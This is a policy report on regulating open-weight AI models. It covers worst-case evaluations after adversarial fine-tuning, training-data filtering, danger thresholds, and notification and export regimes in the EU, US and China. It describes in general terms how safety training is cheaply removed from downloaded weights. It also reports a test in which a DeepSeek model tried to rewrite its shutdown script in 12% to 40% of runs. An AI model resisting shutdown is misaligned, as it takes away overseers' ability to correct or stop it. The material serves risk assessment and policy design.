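Few developers of the strongest open-weight models have signed the Code. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Mistral, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and all five have published weights for some of their models. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and NVIDIA were not listed.

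Kroet (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign the Code because it believed the Code restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that the first signatories included no Chinese companies. If companies outside the Code supply models with systemic risk in the EU, the AI Office has to judge each company's own method of compliance, and their reports may be hard to compare.

Developers can publish a framework without signing the Code. Meta rejected the Code but has published one. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. This has begun to change among Chinese developers, as Z.ai has since co-written a risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI.

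METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, has published a sample framework that companies can use as a starting point. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU Code, but also on SB 53. This suggests that a developer covered by both could use one document for most of its duties.

Moonshot published safety figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro without having signed the Code. The figures are useful, but they are not a full risk report. They include exploit-test scores both with and without Moonshot's data filtering, so readers can see how little the safeguard achieved, which a statement that Moonshot had "reduced cyber risk" would have hidden.

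The two scores would be only a small part of a Model Report. Moonshot would also have to explain why it considered the released model's score acceptable when it was more than double K3's, how its testers drew out the model's abilities, and whether fine-tuning could restore the skills it had tried to remove. It would have to provide random samples from the test and involve outside evaluators or justify not doing so. It would have to do similar work for biological and other weapons, loss of control and manipulation, since a hacking score is almost no evidence about those risks.

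## Testing the model in the form others could give it

Moonshot's published exploit scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro describe the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and the result may refuse less or know more than the released model. A worst-case evaluation tests what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. Before release, testers modify a copy with the skill and money they expect a real attacker to have, then run the usual tests of dangerous abilities on it.

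Testing an open-weight model only as released understates what it can do once others modify it. A refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI gives for human experts. A model may also lack a skill that someone could train into it at modest cost, and a test that only removes the refusals would miss this.

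Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, ordinary tests are most misleading for the large models that compute thresholds cover.

Modified copies are also common. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper counts about 7,000 open models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), undoing a model's safety training can cost as little as a few hundred dollars in computing, and nobody evaluates the altered versions before people use them.

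A worst-case evaluation is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If the modified copy completes a dangerous task, an attacker could clearly obtain the same ability. If it fails, a better-funded or more skilful team might still succeed.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The main published example is a study OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI explains in the model card that it treated gpt-oss differently from a closed model because the release could not be undone. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to find the most an attacker could do with the model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests.

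The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's most effective in-house methods. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because they considered the model far from dangerous in that area.

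The study compared the model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used o3 as a stand-in for OpenAI's own danger threshold because the company had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The open-weight models represented what attackers could already download.

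| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the strongest, but clearly ahead on only one test |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking competition problems, professional level | Worse | Not compared |
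| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology scores rose mainly because the modified model no longer refused and was better at using a web browser. Extra training in hacking made little difference to the hacking scores. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. This result may not hold for models much better at hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

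Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their findings were part of the evidence behind OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because the researchers modified only gpt-oss. The other models would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study more likely overstated than understated the risk that gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and the modified gpt-oss roughly matched it on SecureBio's tests. Much therefore depended on the fourth test, which measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols.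 An early version of that test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including at least part of each of the six that METR considered urgent. The main unresolved problem was that OpenAI did not reveal its thresholds for biology or explain how it had chosen them. It told METR that it had set them internally in advance. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but not how far either model was from the level that would have concerned OpenAI.

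The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review did not cover anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

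### How few developers test this way

OpenAI's study, for all its gaps, remains unusual. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose language models in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights:

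| Safeguard | Model families whose documents mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe material from the training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

Some developers may have taken these steps without reporting them, and the researchers did not judge the quality of what developers did report. Two of the six mentions of data filtering, for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, are no longer than three sentences. The researchers also examined image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes, and found no mention of tests after tampering in the generators' documents.

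In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) later reviewed a larger set of models, covering 37 families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones, and they propose four approaches matched to those risks. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none. Casper co-wrote both reviews, so they are not fully independent, but anyone can check the public documents.

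Developers also have no standard testing method. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern testing. An attack's result can depend on small choices in its setup, and a safeguard that holds against one attack may fail against another. Some researchers report how many training steps a safeguard withstood, while others report the amount of text, computing power or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. Most studies consider only further training, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safety. Trying every combination would cost too much.

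This gives a developer room to choose a weak attack and report that its model held up. Research on new safeguards shows how much the choice of testers matters. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that, when separate teams attacked the same kinds of safeguard, the best result was only several hundred training steps. (In one step, the model processes a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights.)

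### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material, which may be why further training undoes them so easily. gpt-oss, for example, has no tamper-resistant safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on all the text and others after removing documents about biology that someone might misuse.

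The filter searched each document for suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document with two or more such terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the total. In a less strict version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects and performed as well as the others on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models largely withstood this and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled the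 safeguard the researchers used for comparison. This matters to companies that adapt a model for honest purposes and don't want to weaken its protections by accident.

The evidence has several limits. The models were far smaller than the example release. The researchers tested knowledge rather than the ability to make a biological weapon, using multiple-choice and similar questions about harmless related facts. The filtered models could still answer well when given a text containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied texts together.

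The attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was small in absolute terms, and suggest that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The dataset they used and its related tests had cost their creators more than $200,000. That cost would deter an amateur, but not an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

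Developers of larger models have had less success with filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This is possibly because the remaining half was enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all such material. Moonshot's filtering also had only a modest effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit score. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and defensive security work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected skills.

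Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and that these come from a small share of documents. A model needs no such facts to write abuse or comply with a harmful request. A developer that reports only "we filtered the training data" therefore tells a regulator very little. The regulator needs to know which subject the developer filtered, how much it removed, and how the model performed after someone tried to put the knowledge back.

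### Whether thresholds should be lower for open weights

Suppose a developer has run a worst-case evaluation and has a score. It still has to decide which score is too high to publish the weights. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues proposed a way to decide, based on four considerations:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and what oversight exists there. For open weights this could be almost anywhere.
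- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to those of an AI developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do to make the harm possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by modifying it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

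The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much a society can absorb.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after others have modified the model, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards, such as releasing the model in stages, limiting access to vetted researchers or offering it only as a hosted service while the developer considers publication. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If the example release could complete a dangerous attack only after modification, its original score would not qualify it for the green zone.

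A developer whose open-weight model falls in the yellow zone mostly has to wait, because limits on access end when the weights are published. Before publishing, it must find a safeguard that still works after release or show that the risk is lower than it thought. Z.ai's willingness to endorse such a zone is notable because the zone could delay the company's own releases.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer loses control of it and so needs a wider margin of safety. They don't say how much lower, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones.

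The size of the margin should depend on which version of the model the developer tests. Suppose a closed model counts as dangerous once it completes 50% of the tasks in a hacking test, and an open-weight model completes 30% as shipped and 55% after modification. Testing the shipped version would catch the open-weight model only if the threshold were 30% or lower, while a 50% threshold would be low enough if the developer tested the modified version. A lower threshold therefore partly substitutes for a worst-case evaluation, and applying both in full would count some of the same risk twice. Some extra margin still makes sense after a worst-case evaluation, because attackers can keep improving their copies for years.

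The strongest objection to a lower threshold comes from the framework's own account of the benefits of openness. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and use it without depending on a few suppliers, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 intrusion. If a lower threshold keeps such a model from defenders, it could leave them worse off against attackers who already have other tools.

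In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws earlier, but they still have to write a fix and get it to every user, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't installed it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

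Defenders can get some of the benefit of an open-weight model before its weights are published. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, and *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American developer Thinking Machines, also favours staged releases and support for defenders. Early access gives vetted partners time to repair their systems before attackers get the model. But smaller organisations outside the vetted group have to wait, and a hosted model can still refuse their requests.

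The argument for a lower threshold is strong in biology, where the main defences include DNA screening, laboratories and public health systems, which a downloadable model does little to improve quickly. It is weaker in hacking, because many defenders can use the model straight away, though probably not fast enough to cancel out the benefit to attackers. Resilience also varies between countries, while published weights reach all of them at once, so a developer that judged the risk by the best-protected country would underestimate it for the rest.

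### What a rule could require developers to state

No test can prove a model safe in every modified form, so rules should require developers to describe their tests precisely enough for others to judge them. The EU Code already expects signatories to match the efforts of a realistic attacker, so the AI Office needs to know which attacker the developer assumed.

The developer should name the team that attacked the model, say whether it was independent, and describe the attacker the team was imitating. Zhang proposes six characteristics for this description: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer of the example release might specify five experienced engineers and one trained biologist, with rented computers, $2 million and six months. Zhang would have developers settle the description before testing, much as medical researchers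 register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the result could decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic.

Developers should report both how much the imagined attacker could spend and how much the testers spent. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. A $100 attack on the same model would reveal far less, yet after either test a developer could truthfully report that it had "tested the model under adversarial fine-tuning".

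A useful baseline is the strongest model that people can already download, modified in the same way as the new one. If the testers modify only the new model, as OpenAI did, the developer should say so and explain which way this biases the comparison. The closed frontier is the wrong baseline for this purpose, although Tse and colleagues suggest lighter testing for models well below it. The developer should also compare the new model's score with a fixed danger threshold because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little to the one before. At least the regulator needs access to the threshold, since METR, which did not have it, could not judge how close gpt-oss had come.

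Uncertainty is easiest to see when a model fails every attempt. If the modified copy fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% level of confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

After 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the estimated success rate falls to about 3%. Even a low rate can matter, because someone with their own copy can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is about 63%. The developer should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the score. It should also list the kinds of modification its testers did not try, and any later changes to the model that would call for a new test.

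Worst-case evaluations can be expensive, and EU law requires regulators to impose no greater burden than necessary. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research on how much information an evaluation must provide and whether a cheaper one would be equally effective. If a model is far weaker than others already available to download, a short comparison may be enough. For the example release, a $1 million attack would cost about 6% as much as the main training run, which seems reasonable because the developer cannot reverse the decision to release the model.

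A developer can make all these statements without giving attackers instructions. OpenAI described its methods only in general terms and did not release the modified versions of gpt-oss.

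## Notice, registration and approval before the weights are published

Test results are most useful to a regulator while the developer can still keep the weights private. They are less urgent for a hosted model because officials can restrict it after launch. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The department had revoked the order by 6 July, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026).

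The department could turn access off and on again because people used the models through servers the company controlled. It couldn't have done this with downloaded files, so officials who want to influence an open-weight release have to act before the upload.

Governments have several instruments for this period. The table starts with simple notice and ends with prohibition.

| Instrument | What officials receive | Can they stop the release? | Example |
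|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Word that a model has crossed, or will cross, a threshold | No | AI Act, Article 52 |
| Early access | The model itself, for testing | No, if the scheme is voluntary | US executive order of June 2026 |
| Registration | A form describing the planned export | The Chinese announcement provides for no refusal | China, since 16 October 2026 |
| Automatic licence | An application that they approve more or less on filing | Only by departing from normal practice | Chinese draft, for open releases |
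| Ordinary licence | An application that they examine | Yes | Chinese draft, for other exports of restricted technology |
| Prohibition | Nothing | Yes | Chinese draft, for prohibited technology |

A ministry that receives a licence application has more power than an agency that tests a model under a voluntary scheme, but the agency may learn far more about the model's dangers.

### The European notification

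Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after a model reaches the compute threshold for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will. The two weeks can start before the model reaches the threshold because, according to the Act's preamble, developers reserve computing power in advance and so can know the total before training ends.

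Suppose the developer of the example release settles the design and books its chips on 16 November 2026, starts training on 1 December and plans to publish the weights on 1 March 2027. The training compute used would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on 24 December, the 24th day of a 34-day run. But the developer will know this on 16 November, so it must notify the Commission by 30 November, the day before training starts.

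The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold, in practice by giving a compute estimate. It can also include the developer's arguments against classifying the model as a systemic risk. It contains no test results, because there is no model to test yet. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before training or publishing the model.

The risk report comes much later. The EU's code of practice can allow signatories to send the test results up to 15 business days after release, so the AI Office could know about the example release 13 weeks in advance but receive the first results three weeks after it.

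The early notice still has some value because officials can use the 13 weeks to ask what the developer plans to test and what kind of attacker its testers will imitate. But they might not think to ask, because Article 52 doesn't require the developer to say that it intends to publish the weights. Adding this to the notification would take developers almost no effort, and the AI Office would know which files to open first.

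A developer whose model crosses the threshold late may give almost no notice before release. The smaller model (7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) could pass 10²⁵ FLOP through further training on text it had generated itself. If its developer decided on that training on 20 February and published on 1 March, the two-week limit for notification would run until 6 March, so a developer that relied on that limit could send its notice after the weights were public. The duty to notify without delay should prevent this. The developer would still have to do the extra testing from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so postponing the release would be safer.

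### Early access in the United States

The American scheme is voluntary and gives officials access to the model itself. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework for these evaluations. The official who confirmed this did not describe its contents, and the White House invited companies to discuss it the next day.

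Open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the reviews would focus on hacking risks in the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An American company that publishes its weights would have no part in the scheme, even voluntarily.

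The reporters give no official reason for the exemption, but they describe an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China. They also note that open models did not yet match the best American models. This was accurate in the summer of 2026 but less so by December, when AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5.

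If open-weight models are exempt because they are less capable, the exemption should depend on capability. Otherwise, an American open-weight model as good at hacking as a closed model under review would be exempt only because of how its developer distributes it. Review before release also matters more for open-weight models. Officials who miss a problem in a closed model can still ask the company to fix it, but a review of an open-weight model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. The better argument for the exemption is marginal risk. If a stronger Chinese model is already available to download, testing a weaker American one for a month would delay the American company and protect very few people.

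The White House had not published the framework when Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote about it on 5 August. An exemption known from anonymous accounts is hard for developers to rely on. Many developers offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Without a published text, they cannot tell whether such a model counts as closed at launch or open from the start. Outside researchers also cannot check whether officials are testing the models they said they would test.

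Thirty days would be a short time for testing in any case. If the example release were eligible, its developer could hand the model over on 30 January and publish it on 1 March, which would give testers 19 business days. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so American testers would finish at about the time the weights went online, and the developer would have no time to fix any problems they found.

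In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted weights that a developer had already published. The department rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, wrote in August that no replacement had appeared and that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. The June order against Anthropic's models restricted the use of a hosted service, so it doesn't contradict this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a future licensing scheme for weights would need free-speech safeguards.

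### China's temporary registration

China has gone further towards a permission system, although so far it treats open releases leniently. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Their Announcement No. 48, published by the commerce ministry (商务部), opened a consultation on the draft, which closed on 15 November. It also introduced a separate, temporary registration duty that applied at once and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

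Under the temporary rule, an exporter must register on the commerce ministry's website before it exports a listed technology. The duty also covers exports that were under way but unfinished on 16 October. It applies in four situations:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- the exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity
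- the commerce ministry specifically requires registration

The announcement does not mention uploading model weights, but an upload fits the second situation because a licence such as MIT lets anyone in any country use the files. The draft excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion applies to people who share copies of a model after its release, but not to the developer who first uploads it, since the weights are still private at that point.

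The form suits an ordinary technology deal better than a public download. It mainly requires details of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. The developer of an open-weight model would have to list the recipient as anyone, the destination as everywhere and the value as zero. None of these details covers what the model can do or how well its safeguards work.

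The ministry told reporters that exporters decide for themselves whether the rule covers their technology (证券时报, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术*). It said it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports, manage them better and guard against potential risks. For now the rule is a duty to give notice, because the announcement sets no waiting period or approval step. A developer may publish once it has registered, even if the ministry doesn't respond.

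The first reported cases went quickly. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The account was trying to calm fears that China was closing its AI industry to the world, so it had a reason to pick cases that went smoothly. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes the companies as having cleared the controls, which makes registration sound more like an approval than it is. On the draft's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro would also have needed registration, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot published the weights during the temporary period.

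### What would change under the final catalogue

The ministry has also explained how the catalogue would work once it takes effect. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report its spokesperson's answers on the main ways a Chinese company can offer a restricted model abroad:

| How the company offers the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other hosted service | Outside the controls |
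| Small version running on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Open-source release | Licence, with automatic approval |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer of a hosted service receives only the model's answers, but someone who downloads the model receives the technology itself. The Chinese draft therefore controls open weights more tightly than hosted models, while the American framework reportedly does the opposite.

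An automatic licence may add little control in practice. The spokesperson said that companies making an open release could basically export as soon as they had filed. An official who approves an application on receipt has not examined the model. But unlike registration, an automatic licence would let the ministry stop approving applications automatically if officials became worried about a release, without needing a new law.

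The automatic licence for open releases presumably doesn't cover prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technology but cannot export prohibited technology at all. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Yuyuan Tantian adds that a model trained on what Chinese law calls core data would be prohibited whatever its size, and one trained on important data would need a licence.

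Much then depends on how officials read the phrase about malicious code. Almost any strong programming model can write some malware if it doesn't refuse, so on a broad reading China would be banning the export of the open models the ministry says it wants to encourage. The ministry more likely means systems built to write malicious code. Still, a developer whose model did very well in hacking tests would have good reason to ask before uploading it.

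### Why Beijing allows open releases

Some Chinese scholars wanted stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May 2026 at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. The most sensitive technology would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed barring the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon. The October draft is much more lenient towards frontier models than Chen's proposal, since a developer can get an automatic licence for an open release without a security assessment.

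Two months before the draft appeared, Cheung and Wang attributed Beijing's general support for open weights largely to China's shortage of computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also helps Beijing win influence in developing countries. An engineer at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, told them that publishing the weights has little effect on China's security, because few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. The engineer's employer benefits from open releases, and the argument does not cover criminals, who can rent the hardware.

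Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government can stop a company from releasing weights by legal or other means. It follows that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors the platforms on which people would have to organise. RANE reports that by July officials had already discussed licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, with Chinese companies.

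### DeepSeek's separate approvals

Officials seldom decide whether a developer may publish, so companies make most of these decisions themselves. DeepSeek described its procedure in a 12-page policy summary on 3 December 2026, then took the document down. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported its disappearance from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, relying on copies that users had saved. DeepSeek gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the policy applies in this form. A company covered by SB 53 would have less freedom to withdraw such a document, because California requires large developers to keep their frameworks public and explain material changes.

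Under the policy, DeepSeek approves a model for use on its website and API separately from approving its weights for download. Before it publishes any model's weights, the company tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of runs with the company's filters active and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the model get it without the filters, so a decision to publish has to rely on the 40% figure, although a decision to host the model could reasonably rely on the 12% figure.

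DeepSeek then compares the model with two others in each area. One is the strongest open-weight model available, and the other is a frontier model that its developer offers only as a service. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
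| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the classification applies separately to each area. A model could be L3 in hacking and L1 in biology, which makes sense because programming skill is weak evidence of knowledge about pathogens. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2 in hacking if DeepSeek had made it. It was much better than K3 at writing exploits, but open-weight models still trailed the newest closed ones.

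The comparison with the strongest open-weight model measures marginal risk, so a model's risk level can fall when a competitor publishes a stronger one. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test and the best closed model solves 70%. A new model that solves 55% is L2 and needs committee approval. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that solves 60%, the 55% model drops to L1 and needs only a routine assessment, although it is just as dangerous. The red lines are meant to set a limit that doesn't move with the competition, but DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If another company had already published a model beyond one of the red lines, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without checking whether it crossed the line too.

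DeepSeek's analysis resembles the method of Tse and colleagues. It takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and judges them by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. However, testing a model without its server-side filters is weaker than a worst-case evaluation.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, law, product and operations, and can invite outside experts. The people who approve a release may therefore include people whose work depends on it. The company records an L3 model's safety margin internally, so outsiders couldn't tell how large it is. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, cautions that it remains to be seen whether AI companies keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. If the law required companies to give the regulator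 a model's tier, the scores behind it and the committee's reasons, the regulator could check whether they do.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro as hosted services.

Developers can learn from a hosted service which requests get past the model's safeguards, and early access gives vetted partners time to fix their own software. Neither stage replaces a worst-case evaluation.

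The stages also have to be long enough. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after the hosted launch. That period included seven business days, about a third of the EU code's 20. AISI and CAISI examined the model in that time, but they called their assessment preliminary. According to Cheung and Wang, Moonshot also uploaded the weights a day earlier than it had announced.

Announcing a release date lets defenders know how long they have to prepare. It also puts pressure on the developer to go ahead, since customers and competitors will notice a delay. A staged release reduces risk only if the results of one stage can delay the next. When the developer announces the date, it should therefore also say which findings would make it wait. For instance, Z.ai could have promised to postpone the release of GLM-5.3's weights if its partners reported a serious flaw in widely used software that they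 couldn't fix in time.

In the European Union, offering a model through an API already puts it on the market, so the risk report is due when the hosted service opens there, not when the weights are published. The longer the hosted stage lasts, the more likely the AI Office is to have the test results before anyone can download the model. Moonshot has not signed the code, but its dates for K3 show how long the hosted stage needs to be. If the company had opened the service in the EU on 16 July and used the 15 extra business days, the full report would have been due on 6 August, ten days after the weights came out.

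### The example release in three jurisdictions

These dates would apply to the developer of the example release if it published the weights without a hosted stage. The European dates for the framework and the report assume the developer has signed the code of practice. The code requires it to confirm the framework no later than four weeks after the notification or two weeks before release, whichever comes first.

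| Date | Step | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Developer settles the design and books the chips | – |
| 30 November | Last day to notify the European Commission | EU |
| 1 December to 3 January | Main training run | – |
| 28 December | Last day to confirm the safety framework | EU |
| 30 January 2027 | Earliest start of a 30-day preview, from which the model is reportedly exempt | US |
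| Before the upload on 1 March | Registration, or an automatic licence if the new catalogue is in force | China, if the developer exports from there |
| 1 March | Risk report or interim report due; weights go online | EU |
| 22 March | Last day for the full report after an interim one | EU |

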